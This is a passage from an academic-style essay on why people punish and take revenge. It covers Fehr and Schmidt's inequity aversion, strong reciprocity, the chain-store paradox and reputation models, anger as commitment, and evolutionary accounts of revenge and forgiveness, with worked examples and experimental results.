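Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple formula for a preference that could produce these results. They call it inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, and assume that it is usually stronger when one is behind. If player i earns xᵢ in a game with n players, that player's utility, or satisfaction with the outcome, is

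Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The first sum adds up how far the other players are ahead of player i, and the second adds up how far they are behind. The number α measures how much player i dislikes being behind, and β measures how much player i dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. For a selfish person, α and β are both 0.

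In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s of the money is 1 − 2s behind the proposer and has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), where α is how strongly the responder dislikes being behind. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so the responder's utility is 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third of the money when α is 1. Responders never reject an equal split, however large α is.

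With two players and a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3, each token spent by the player who is behind narrows the gap by 2. This is worth 2α to that player, so punishing is worthwhile when α is more than 1/2, and it remains worthwhile until the two are level. At a ratio of 1:1, both players lose the same amount and the gap doesn't change, so an inequity-averse person would never punish, whatever their α.

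In larger groups, the punisher also cares about falling behind people who do not punish. In the earlier example, three players contribute 20 tokens each and a free rider contributes nothing. The table shows how one contributor, Anna, would feel about spending one token on punishment.

| Who spends 1 token | Anna | Each other contributor | Free rider | Anna's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 24 | 44 | 24 − 20α/3 |
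| Anna alone | 23 | 24 | 41 | 23 − 20α/3 |
| The other two contributors | 24 | 23 | 38 | 24 − 14α/3 − 2β/3 |
| All three contributors | 23 | 23 | 35 | 23 − 4α |

If Anna punishes alone, she gets 2 tokens closer to the free rider but falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. These effects cancel out whatever her α, so she spends a token for no benefit. If the other two are each going to spend a token on punishment, joining them gets her 2 tokens closer to the free rider without putting her behind them. It also spares her the discomfort of being ahead of people who paid when she didn't. She is better off joining if α + β is more than 1.5.

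So inequity-averse contributors face a coordination problem. Three people who would punish together may all do nothing because each expects to punish alone. If they coordinate, they can each spend 2.5 tokens on punishment, which leaves all four players with 21.5. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so the threat works. Unlike self-interested players, these contributors would want to carry it out.

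Fehr and Schmidt used rejections in ultimatum games to estimate how common such people are. They assumed that 30 percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4, and that those with an α of at least 1 have a β of 0.6. If punishing costs about a fifth of what the punished player loses, which they took as typical of Fehr and Gächter's experiments, even a lone punisher gains if their α is above 1.5. They calculated that 61 percent of random groups of four would contain enough willing punishers to sustain full contribution. This was roughly in line with the final round among Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, in which 82.5 percent of players contributed everything.

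But the result depends on how much it costs to punish. At a ratio of 1:3, the same assumptions give only about 20 percent of groups. Contributions in Boston and Copenhagen averaged about 90 percent of the endowment at that ratio, so either people there care more about fairness than Fehr and Schmidt assumed or something else also makes them punish.

### Intentions and spite

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, only outcomes matter, so a contributor would be just as willing to punish someone who was ahead because of a computer error as someone who had chosen to free ride. In 1993, the economist Matthew Rabin published a model in which people respond to intentions instead. A player judges an act unkind if the other player intended to leave them with less than a fair payoff, and is then willing to give up some of their own payoff to hurt that player. Since this judgement depends on what the players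 believe about one another, Rabin needed a more complicated kind of game theory, in which beliefs directly affect how satisfied people are.

Fehr and Schmidt point out that Rabin's model covers only two players who choose at the same time. In a game where one player moves first, the model predicts that the second may cooperate even after the first has cheated, which people almost never do. Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher adapted Rabin's idea to games in which players take turns, and their version avoids this mistake.

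Fehr and Schmidt also argue that their α may partly reflect a wish to punish bad intentions, since players in these games usually infer a bad intention from an unequal outcome. They cite an ultimatum experiment by Sally Blount in which some responders rejected low offers even when a random device had made them, but responders demanded more when a person had chosen the offer. If α does partly reflect this wish, the same person would have a higher α when someone is to blame, so α would not be a fixed taste for equality.

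David Levine's 1997 model assumes that people are altruistic or spiteful to varying degrees and care less about the welfare of someone who seems spiteful. A person who values each token another player loses at more than a third of a token of their own will give up one token to make that player lose three, even if they are already ahead. Fehr and Schmidt object that the model cannot explain why people give money away when they alone decide how to share it. It also has difficulty explaining why the same people free ride when punishment is impossible and cooperate when it is possible.

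The models differ most clearly on retaliation. Inequity aversion cannot explain why the free rider in the first example of a quarrel struck back, because even after the fine the player was still ahead of everyone else. Striking back makes more sense if the free rider was spiteful to begin with or saw the fine as a hostile act. Some players in Hopfensitz and Reuben's experiment also retaliated when they had at least as much money as their punisher.

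### Strong reciprocity and its origins

The wish to punish is only a proximate explanation, and does not account for why people have a preference that makes them materially worse off. Many behavioural economists and anthropologists explain this preference with the theory of strong reciprocity. Fehr and Henrich use "strong reciprocity" to mean the willingness of many people to reciprocate gifts and punish breaches of norms, even in anonymous one-shot encounters with unrelated strangers. Defenders of the theory argue that this disposition spread because groups that had it cooperated better.

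Explanations of this preference first have to solve the second-order free-rider problem, the dilemma over who will do the punishing. Contributors who leave punishment to others keep more money than the punishers and should gradually replace them, and then free riders can take over. Punishing those who fail to punish only moves the problem up a level, since someone has to pay for that punishment too.

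Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Joseph Henrich and others have proposed solutions that depend on how the costs change as cooperation spreads. In the four-player game, contributing 20 tokens leaves a player 12 tokens worse off than keeping them, however many of the others contribute. The cost of punishing, however, depends on how many people free ride. If a punisher spends 5 tokens on each free rider but meets one only every 20 rounds, punishing costs an average of 0.25 tokens a round. Once cooperation is established, people who contribute without punishing therefore have only a tiny advantage over punishers.

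Competition between groups could outweigh such a small advantage. Members of a group earn 32 tokens each if they all contribute, compared with 20 if they all free ride. If richer groups are more likely to survive famines, win wars or attract imitators, the habit of punishing can spread along with them. Fehr and Gächter found that groups earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it in the first round, but by the last round punishment raised earnings by 10 percent in the reshuffled groups and 20 percent in the fixed ones.

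Cultural learning could have a similar effect. Even a weak tendency to copy what most people nearby do could preserve a habit that costs 0.25 tokens a round, but not one that costs 12. Neighbouring groups would also settle on different customs, so competition between groups could favour some customs over others.

Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, tested whether people adjust their punishment to what others do. They paired 999 people for a one-shot game. Participants stated how much they would pay to punish a partner who cheated, depending on how earlier players had behaved. Those earlier players had no influence on anyone's earnings. Many participants punished the same amount whatever earlier players had done. But a large group punished cheats more heavily when most earlier players had cooperated, raising their average from 1.6 to 6.3 points. Others matched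 the earlier players' punishment, going from 0.8 points when nobody had punished to 6.5 when everyone had punished as much as possible.

Li and colleagues then simulated a population with these habits. In the long run, cooperation won if the share of people who always punish cheats, plus half the share who adjust to others, was more than one half. If 30 percent always punish, for example, more than 40 percent must be willing to punish when enough others cooperate or punish. The model shows how people who copy others can help cooperation get started. But it keeps each person's habit fixed, so it does not show why punishers would survive in competition with people who let others do the punishing.

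That is also the weakest point of the larger theory. Punishing costs little only when free riders are already rare. A lone punisher among three free riders would spend 15 tokens a round, and competition between groups has to overcome that cost before cooperation can become established. The theory also requires groups to stay different even though people move and marry between them.

### Revenge as a by-product or a disagreement

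People often punish cooperators, which seems strange if punishment evolved to sustain cooperation. Defenders of strong reciprocity can explain this in two ways.

One explanation is that retaliation is a by-product of the anger people feel when they are harmed. This anger makes people punish cheats, but it is crude, and it may also make a cheat angry at whoever imposed the fine. A group would do better if its members got angry only at real offences, but a disposition can spread despite such errors if it does more good than harm overall. This is plausible where people rarely strike back. It is harder to believe for the "Revenge Only" groups in Rennes, where retaliation wiped out nearly all the gains from cooperation, though the experimenters had designed that version so that people could use the second stage for little except retaliation.

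The other explanation is that the two sides disagree about the norm. A contributor may think everyone should give the same amount, while a free rider may think people are entitled to keep their own money. The free rider would then see the fine as an unprovoked attack and strike back to enforce a rule against attacking people. Herrmann and colleagues' results from the 16 cities could partly reflect such disagreements.

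Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement* (2012), found that people punish members of their own group by a different standard than members of another group. They had 200 participants play a one-shot public goods game in pairs of groups. In some versions, players could punish members of the other group, whose free riding cost them nothing. People punished members of their own group mainly for departing from what the others gave. They punished members of the other group mainly to promote efficiency, which in this game meant high contributions. Someone who gave as little as everyone else in their group could therefore avoid punishment from its members but still be punished by an outsider.

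But disagreement about norms cannot fully explain retaliation. A free rider who thinks that nobody should be fined for keeping their own money should object equally to fines from victims and bystanders. In Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis's experiment, offenders were much more likely to retaliate against victims than against bystanders, which suggests that they also cared about why they were being punished.

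### Punishers who do not cooperate

Strong reciprocity combines cooperating with people who cooperate and punishing those who cheat. If both behaviors come from the same disposition, the people who punish should mostly be the people who cooperate.

Most of the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiments fits this view, with between 60 and 70 percent of punishments going from a higher contributor to a lower one. Some of the rest may have been mistakes, and others may have come from the motives already suggested for antisocial punishment, such as revenge or a wish to get ahead.

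In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that cooperators punished almost only defectors, but defectors also imposed considerable punishment on cooperators. In Li and colleagues' game, players could punish only a partner who had cheated, yet some players who had also cheated were willing to pay to punish.

A defender of the theory can reply that what people contribute is a poor measure of how cooperative they are. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the people who most dislike being behind are the keenest to punish, but also the quickest to stop contributing if they expect others to exploit them. So a low contributor who punishes someone even less generous may have wanted to cooperate but expected to be exploited. This does not explain why anyone punishes people who gave more than they did. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some people enjoy being ahead,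 but that does not explain such punishment in the four-player example either. If the free rider pays 1 token to take 3 from a contributor, the free rider gets 2 tokens further ahead of that person but loses 1 token of their lead over each of the other two, so their total lead stays the same.

Defenders of strong reciprocity could instead argue that defectors who punish have a different motive from cooperators who do. That would be consistent with Falk and colleagues' results, since the defectors stopped punishing when they could no longer affect the payoff gap. But strong reciprocity would then explain only why cooperators punish.

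### Punishment that enforces harmful norms

People will also punish others for refusing to waste money. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the public goods game so that contributing made the group poorer. In one version, each unit a player contributed paid 0.2 units to each of the four members, so the group got back only 0.8 units. Contributing nothing was best for both the player and the group.

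Without punishment, players soon learned to give very little, averaging 0.7 units per round, compared with 3.4 when punishment was allowed. The extra contributions cost each player an average of 10.8 units over the game, not counting what they spent on punishing or lost by being punished. When contributing neither helped nor harmed the group overall, punishment raised the average from 1.6 units to 5.6. Across both versions, people who gave less than the other members received about three and a half times as much punishment as those who gave more.

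Players could not tell who had punished them, and in a survey afterwards hardly any mentioned retaliation. They mostly said they had punished for fairness or to make others contribute. To check whether the players were following a norm, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions for the wasteful game to another 115 people. These people rated how socially appropriate each contribution was, and earned money if they chose the most common answer. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. Some also saw the record of a group that could punish, and the more punishment they saw, the more strongly they tended to condemn giving nothing.

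Abbink and colleagues recognise that some punishers may have been extorting money. A player who frightens the other three into giving 10 units each receives 6 units, even though the group loses. The survey of norms shows that a shared rule existed, but not that the punishers were following it, so the experiment does not rule out intimidation.

A preference for fairness predicts this behaviour quite well. Someone who contributes to a wasteful project ends up behind someone who does not, and can still feel cheated. The results are harder to reconcile with the theory that the disposition evolved because it supports cooperation, since it can support almost any rule. Boyd and his colleague Peter Richerson made this point theoretically in a 1992 paper on how punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "or anything else" in large groups. Their followers can reply that people evolved to enforce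 whatever norms they grow up with, and that competition between groups then eliminates the worst norms. But this may be slow. Abbink and colleagues mention honour killings, and cultures of honour in which people must respond violently to trivial insults. People who take revenge in such a culture are also obeying a norm, and may be punished if they refuse.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics can object that a taste for punishment does not explain why people punish. If an economist infers from a rejected offer that the responder dislikes unfairness, and then cites that dislike to explain the rejection, the argument is circular. Reasoning this way also makes the theory impossible to refute, because a suitable preference can account for any choice.

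Fehr and Schmidt reply that the preference must also predict behaviour in other games. They recommend measuring people's α and β in one game and testing whether those values predict the same people's behaviour in another. Their formula also predicts when fairness will not matter. In a market experiment run in four countries, nine sellers competed to trade with a single buyer, and in every country competition soon drove them to offer the buyer everything. The formula predicts this even if all the sellers care strongly about fairness, because no single seller can prevent an unequal outcome by holding out.

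The Amsterdam experiment, in which victims could destroy their own earnings before a taker got a share of them, allows another rough test. At a demand of 70 percent, destroying everything cost a victim 4.50 guilders but cut the taker's lead from 21 guilders to 15. An inequity-averse victim prefers this if 6α is more than 4.5, which means an α above 0.75. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt drew from ultimatum games, 40 percent of people have an α that high. At demands above 75 percent, 70 percent of people should destroy everything. Of the victims who faced demands of 70 percent or more, 42 percent destroyed income, which is at the low end of the predicted range but respectable for numbers taken from a different game. The formula also predicts the all-or-nothing pattern of their choices.

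The formula has also failed in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. It predicts that people will give either nothing or half, depending on whether their β is above 0.5. In one experiment, 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt can accommodate this by assuming that people mind a large lead disproportionately more than a small one. The change is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, and a theory that can always be adjusted this way gradually loses its power to predict.

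A more serious problem is that inequity aversion cannot be cooperators' only motive for punishing defectors. If it were, they would stop when punishing could not reduce inequality, but Falk and colleagues found that they spent even more on it. Cooperators could still have a preference for repaying unkindness.

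## The view that intimidation is rational because others are watching

Game theorists have shown that people can gain by hurting someone at an immediate loss to themselves, even if they don't care about fairness or revenge. Someone who cares only about money may profit this way if other people are watching who might otherwise cause trouble later, whether or not the target did anything wrong.

### The chain-store paradox

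The economist Reinhard Selten set out the standard example in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local rival is thinking of opening a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each knows everything that has happened so far. If a rival opens, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, restates the game with these payoffs:

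| In one town | Chain | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The rival opens and the chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| The rival opens and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

No norm protects the chain, because opening a shop breaks no rule. If the chain fights, this is pure intimidation.

Fighting a rival costs the chain 2, but the chain gains an extra 3 in every later town where the fight keeps a rival out, so deterring one rival is enough to repay the cost. In Trockel's example, the chain fights the first seven rivals and earns nothing in those towns, but the next nine rivals stay out. By the 16th town the chain has earned 45, compared with the 40 it would have earned by sharing all 20 markets.

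Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the 20th town, the chain has no rivals left to frighten, so it shares and the last rival opens. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier town, as in a public goods game with a known number of rounds, so all 20 rivals open and the chain never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that on this reasoning, a rival would confidently expect the chain to share even if the chain had fought every previous rival.

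Selten did not expect well-informed people to play this way. He called the conflict between the logic and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

### How a small doubt makes the threat work

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly but made the rivals slightly unsure about the chain. Suppose the rivals think there is a one in ten chance that the chain would rather fight than share, perhaps because its owner enjoys being tough. An ordinary chain, which loses money by fighting, can now gain by acting as if it preferred to fight. If it shared even once, rivals would know it was ordinary, and every later rival would open.

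The table applies Kreps and Wilson's solution to Selten's payoffs. A rival that opens gains 1 if the chain shares and loses 1 if the chain fights, so it opens only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half.

| Town | What the rival does | Chance that an ordinary chain would fight | Chance of a fight, as the rival sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | Stays out | 100% | 100% |
| 17 | Stays out | 78% | 80% |
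| 18 | Opens | 33% | 40% |
| 19, after a fight in town 18 | Stays out two times in three | 33% | 50% |
| 20, after fights in towns 18 and 19 | Stays out two times in three | 0% | 50% |

The ordinary chain earns 5 in each of the first 17 towns without fighting. It can expect about 2 in each of the last three, for a total of about 91 instead of 40.

The chain becomes less willing to fight near the end because it has fewer markets left to protect. In town 18, fighting costs it 2 and gives it a two in three chance of gaining 3 in the next town, so it breaks even. It also has to be unpredictable. If an ordinary chain always fought in town 18, the next rival would learn nothing from a fight and would open anyway. But if an ordinary chain never fought there, a single fight would convince everyone that it was a real fighter, and bluffing would be well worth the cost.

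Even a tiny probability that the chain is a real fighter can be enough to deter rivals, because it rises quickly with each fight. A rival opens only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. Since a real fighter always fights, seeing a fight at least doubles the probability that the chain is one. A probability of one in ten can double only three times without exceeding 100%, so only a few rivals can find it worthwhile to open, however many towns there are. Kreps and Wilson calculate that with a probability of one in a thousand, rivals still stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

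Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by making rivals unsure about something different. In their model, fighting always costs the chain money in the short run, but rivals suspect it might be following a simple rule, such as fighting everyone or sharing the market with everyone. As these suspicions become very small, the chance of a fight falls towards zero, but the chance that the threat keeps rivals out does not necessarily fall with it. Intimidation can therefore work in a market where nobody fights, which makes it hard to measure by counting fights.

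The real examples Milgrom and Roberts give are suggestive at best. Government studies in the early twentieth century found that shipping lines had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. Milgrom and Roberts admit it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to scare off other companies. Still, anyone thinking of entering an industry with a century of such behaviour might well expect the same treatment.

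Kreps and Wilson also identify a weakness in the theory. They suspect a theorist could make such a model predict almost anything by choosing the right small doubt. We can't learn from game theory which doubts people really have, but experiments can help. Some of the Amsterdam victims gave up money to hurt a greedy taker. If that is at all typical, it's reasonable to think that a stranger might retaliate at a loss, and calculating people can exploit this belief.

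### Commitment and anger

An ordinary chain's threat to fight is hard to believe because the chain can change its mind after a rival opens. Trockel proposes a solution that doesn't depend on rivals doubting the chain's motives. He has the chain choose its response before it learns whether the rival has opened. If the rival stays out, planning to fight doesn't reduce the chain's profit, so "stay out" and "fight" can form an equilibrium, and earlier fights can lead later rivals to expect the chain to fight. Trockel considers the change in timing harmless because the chain's choice matters only if a rival opens, but the change also prevents the chain from backing down once a rival has opened.

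The economist Thomas Schelling saw that giving up this chance can be an advantage, and *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) gives examples from the Cold War. A government can make a threat credible by stretching a "trip wire" across an enemy's path or by making retaliation a matter of national honour. It can also give the weapons to whoever is most determined to use them. Schelling describes strategy as the exploitation of potential force, and nobody has to carry out a threat that works perfectly. A threat must also leave the other side an acceptable way out, because an enemy who expects to be destroyed anyway has no reason to give in.

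The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions can commit people to actions they would not choose by calculation. Robert Frank, another economist, developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a thief wants to steal a $200 briefcase and knows that the owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. A calculating owner would let the matter drop, so the thief could safely steal the briefcase. But if the thief knows that the owner would be furious enough to go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone.

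An angry owner who acts on the temper loses $300 per theft, even after getting the briefcase back, while a calm owner loses only $200. But the angry owner loses less overall if the temper prevents more than a third of the thefts a calm owner would suffer. Someone known for retaliating at a loss may seldom have to retaliate.

A bad temper deters theft only if people can see it before they decide whether to steal. If an owner seems mild until his briefcase is taken, his anger may drive him to retaliate at a loss, but it won't have prevented the theft. The signs of anger must also be hard to fake, or thieves would learn to ignore them. Frank argues that people cannot fully control their faces and voices, so others can often recognise real emotion. Kreps and Wilson's model suggests that deterrence can survive some bluffing. But the more bluffers among people who look tough, the less likely any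 one of them is to be a real fighter, and the earlier others will risk a challenge.

*Credible Threats* (2025) reports some experimental evidence that threats can affect the person who makes them. In its model, anger depends on people's beliefs, including what they expected to receive, so a person who has threatened to punish bad treatment may expect better treatment and be angrier if it does not come. In some sessions, one player could send messages to the other. Threats changed what players expected and deterred people from taking advantage of the situation. They also increased costly punishment, which would be surprising if threats were only bluffs. The results fit the idea that anger makes threats credible, but they do not show that people have tempers because tempers deter others.

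### When two tough players meet

A tough reputation works best against people who have something to lose and no reputation of their own to defend. Schelling notes that threats often cannot control "madmen" or small children. Threats also often fail when two people who never back down confront each other.

Kreps and Wilson modelled a chain store facing a single rival that could enter its market again and again, instead of a line of different rivals. The chain is unsure whether this rival would keep entering even if it always had to fight, so both sides have a reputation to protect. Each may keep fighting in the hope that the other is about to give in.

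The chain and its rival each keep fighting because there is just enough chance that the other will give up, and that chance can be small. Suppose the payoffs are Selten's and ten rounds remain after this one. The chain loses 2 by fighting again but gains about 30 over the remaining rounds if the rival then gives up, so fighting is worthwhile if there is about a one in 15 chance of that. The rival loses 1 by fighting and would gain 10 if the chain gave in, so it needs only about a one in ten chance.

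Once a chain and its rival are both fighting, an ordinary firm on either side can expect to earn no more than if it had given in immediately. If both are real fighters, neither ever gives in. Milgrom and Roberts think this model closely resembles the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, where it competed with Maxwell House. They suggest those price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City.

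A rival who will meet the chain only once has much less reason to fight for a reputation. Anger that protects someone from passing thieves could therefore ruin them in a small community where everyone else is just as quick to anger and expects to meet them again.

### A reputation for being trustworthy

Punishing can earn someone a reputation for toughness, which keeps people away or makes them yield. It can also make others more willing to do business with the punisher, because people who see a bystander punish someone for being selfish may conclude that the bystander is not selfish.

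In 2006 the psychologist Pat Barclay tested whether people trusted punishers more than non-punishers, but found little effect. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this was because observers could also see whether people had helped others, which was a better sign of trustworthiness. They propose that trustworthy people lose less overall by punishing selfishness, because they may gain more when others cooperate and tend to attract partners who can protect them from retaliation. Untrustworthy people have less to gain by punishing, so observers can learn something about a person's character from whether they punish.

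Jordan and colleagues tested this in online games. A participant could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money with someone else. In some versions, the participant could also share money with a stranger, instead of or as well as punishing. An observer then decided how much money to send to the participant. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the participant decided how much to return. Each version had about 400 pairs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more observers sent to participants who had punished or helped, and how much more those participants returned.

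| Comparison | Options available | Extra sent by observers | Extra returned by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers with non-punishers | Punishing only | 16 | 8 |
| Punishers with non-punishers | Punishing and helping | 4 | No significant difference |
| Helpers with non-helpers | Helping only | 39 | 25 |
| Helpers with non-helpers | Punishing and helping | 37 | 22 |

When punishing was the only way for participants to show they were trustworthy, those who punished were more trustworthy than those who didn't, and observers expected this. But helping was a much stronger signal of trustworthiness, and when participants could also help, the share who punished fell from 41 to 30 percent.

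Observers might have sent punishers more money because they thought punishers were dangerous. To check this, Jordan and colleagues ran another experiment in which some observers made offers in an ultimatum game instead of a trust game. An observer who thinks the other player will angrily reject a low offer should offer more. But observers in the ultimatum game offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, while observers in the trust game again sent punishers 16 points more. Punishing a selfish stranger seems to make someone look fair much more than tough.

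This does not show that toughness matters less in general, because all of these punishers were unharmed bystanders and their targets had been selfish. A person who takes revenge for being harmed may look more dangerous and less fair. Punishing somebody generous could also frighten onlookers, but it would give them little reason to trust the punisher. The desire to look trustworthy could therefore help explain why bystanders enforce norms. It cannot easily explain why people take revenge or punish cooperators, but the desire to intimidate might.

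### Tests of toughness in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had participants play a version of Selten's game in which a monopolist faces eight rivals in a row. In some sessions, the experimenters made some monopolists "strong", so fighting was always their most profitable choice. The others were "weak" and lost money on each fight. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, as the reputation theory would suggest, but they also did this in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists to imitate.

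The entrants in those sessions may have suspected that some people enjoy fighting, and that doubt would be enough for Kreps and Wilson's theory to apply. Some monopolists may also have really enjoyed fighting, or may not have reasoned backwards from the end. It is impossible to tell which from the behaviour alone. Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions, so people try to build reputations but do not seem to follow the strategy the theory predicts.

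Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the players' choices were so simple that we may learn little about real markets from the results. A real company can choose from many prices. In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied markets in which the threat was a price cut. The prospect of a cut discouraged potential rivals from entering, and the established seller could charge monopoly prices. This shows that people respond to the threat. But the reduced prices stayed above cost, so the seller could carry out the threat without selling at a loss. The study is therefore weaker evidence that people will accept a loss to look tough.

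### Punishing when nobody will find out

The main problem for these theories is that people also punish anonymously, when it cannot earn them a reputation for toughness or trustworthiness. Fehr and Gächter's players could not recognise anyone they had met in an earlier round, but they still fined free riders. Players in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment did not learn who had punished them, and many still punished cooperators.

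Some of Fehl and colleagues' players also punished heavily in the last round, often to settle an old score, even though a reputation could no longer help them. An ordinary chain in Kreps and Wilson's model would never do that. Defenders of the reputation theory can say that these people were the real fighters whom more calculating players imitate. But the theory would then explain only the imitators, and explaining the fighters would still require something like the preferences that behavioural economists propose.

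The theory that anger is a commitment better explains retaliation in a last round. Anger that disappeared whenever it stopped being useful would not commit anyone to anything, so people with real tempers should sometimes retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Their tempers may still benefit them overall. Evolutionary psychologists similarly propose that natural selection gave people a desire for revenge because it deterred mistreatment.

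Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, defend the trustworthiness theory in a similar way. In daily life, other people usually find out what we do, and checking whether they will takes time and effort and can make us look calculating. Many people may therefore act by default as if their reputation were at stake, even when it isn't. For example, someone who missed a charity collection for the homeless at work might later hear a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. Even with no colleagues there to impress, this person may be angrier than someone who had the chance to donate.

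They tested this in anonymous online experiments. In seven experiments with 8,440 participants, people reported more outrage at someone's selfishness if they had not had a chance to share money themselves. In four others, with 6,076 participants, people were also more likely to pay to punish when they could not share. The opportunity to share had a larger effect on anonymous punishment among people who relied less on careful deliberation, as one would expect if habit was responsible. The effect was no larger for these people when their reputation was at stake.

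These results make it plausible that concern for reputation affects punishment even when nobody is watching. However, they are about people's wish to look trustworthy. A similar test for toughness would examine whether people retaliate more harshly in private when they have had no other chance to show that they are dangerous.

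## The view that revenge evolved to deter mistreatment

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that natural selection spread the desire for revenge because people who hit back when others robbed or hurt them suffered less mistreatment and so raised more children. They disagree with clinical psychologists who treat this desire as a kind of disease and forgiveness as the cure. They compare the desire to a cough, which is unpleasant but part of the body's defences.

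In this theory, anger is enough to make someone take revenge, whereas a chain store that fights to scare off rivals has to work out that fighting will be profitable.

McCullough and colleagues define revenge as harm that comes from a mental system that evolved for deterrence, which makes their theory true by definition. It is more useful to keep the ordinary meaning of revenge and treat deterrence as a possible explanation for why people are inclined to take it.

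### How retaliation deters

Suppose an aggressor gains 2 by taking something from a victim, who loses 1. If the victim does nothing, the aggressor has every reason to do it again. If the victim retaliates and makes him lose 3, he ends up 1 behind. But McCullough and colleagues point out that this loss changes his behaviour only if he connects it with what he did and expects the same response next time. Retaliation should therefore work best when it is predictable. They cite the sociologist Linda Molm's 1997 analysis of five experiments in which pairs of people could reward or punish each other 250 times in a row. Pairs rewarded each other more if they often punished in return for an earlier punishment, and less if they often punished regardless of what the other had just done.

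People who see someone take revenge can also learn not to mistreat that person. According to a 1982 study by Felson, an argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to turn violent if a third person is present. The men may be protecting their reputations, though the third person may also be egging them on. McCullough and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments have found that an audience has no effect.

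People also hold back when they merely expect retaliation. In an experiment Diamond published in 1977, male students wrote an essay and read a harsh, insulting review of it. A day later they could give the reviewer ten electric shocks, which were in fact fake, and choose their strength. Those who expected the reviewer to have a turn at shocking them back chose weaker shocks. These students were themselves taking revenge, so the fear of retaliation can discourage revenge as well as mistreatment.

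Avengers may get hurt, provoke a counter-attack or lose a useful relationship. McCullough and colleagues expect people to take revenge when the benefits of deterrence outweigh such costs. If c is the cost of taking revenge, h is the harm each future offence would do and n is the number of offences that revenge would prevent, the condition is

c < h × n.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A neighbour steals one of a herder's goats. If the herder does nothing, the neighbour will steal six more over the next few years, and three other people who hear about it will each steal one. If he beats the neighbour up, the neighbour will steal only two more, and only one of the other three will steal a goat. Revenge therefore prevents six thefts. The risk of injury and of a counter-attack is as bad for the herder as losing four goats, so he comes out two goats ahead. The table shows how this result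 changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Cost of revenge, in goats | Thefts prevented | Net gain, in goats |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Nobody else hears about the theft | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The herder is much stronger than the neighbour | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| The neighbour would never have stolen again anyway | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| The neighbour would stop giving the herder help worth five goats | 9 | 6 | −3 |

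In this calculation, the neighbour's past theft of the goat matters only as a sign of what he and others will do next. An avenger probably doesn't see it that way, but the theory requires only that, on average, the desire for revenge benefited those who felt it.

### When forgiving pays more

The last two rows of the table describe people the herder would do better to forgive. McCullough and colleagues propose that humans have a second set of mechanisms for such cases, which hold back revenge and help repair the relationship. They do not count it as forgiveness when a weak person lets an offence pass because the offender is too dangerous to confront.

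If they are right, people should forgive more readily when the offender is unlikely to repeat the offence and when the relationship is worth keeping. Evidence supports both predictions. People forgive more readily if the harm was unintentional or if the offender apologises and makes amends. Amends that require a sacrifice work better than words, which are easy to fake. In a 2010 study, McCullough and his colleagues followed people for 100 days after someone had hurt them. Those who valued the relationship more forgave faster, even after the researchers accounted for how close they felt to the offender and how painful the offence was. Chimpanzees, wolves and several other animals are also more likely to make friendly contact after a fight if the opponent is a valuable partner.

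It is hard to tell whether someone has forgiven an offence or is only waiting to take revenge. In a commentary published with the paper, Mark McCoy and Todd Shackelford argue that selection would have favoured people who pretended to forgive, because they could enjoy the benefits of the relationship and still take revenge if the offender cheated again.

### Anger as bargaining

Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed a related explanation in 2009, called the recalibrational theory of anger. It starts from the weight that people put on one another's welfare relative to their own, which evolutionary psychologists call a welfare tradeoff ratio. If I care half as much about your welfare as about my own, I will do up to 2 units of harm to you to gain 1 unit of benefit for myself.

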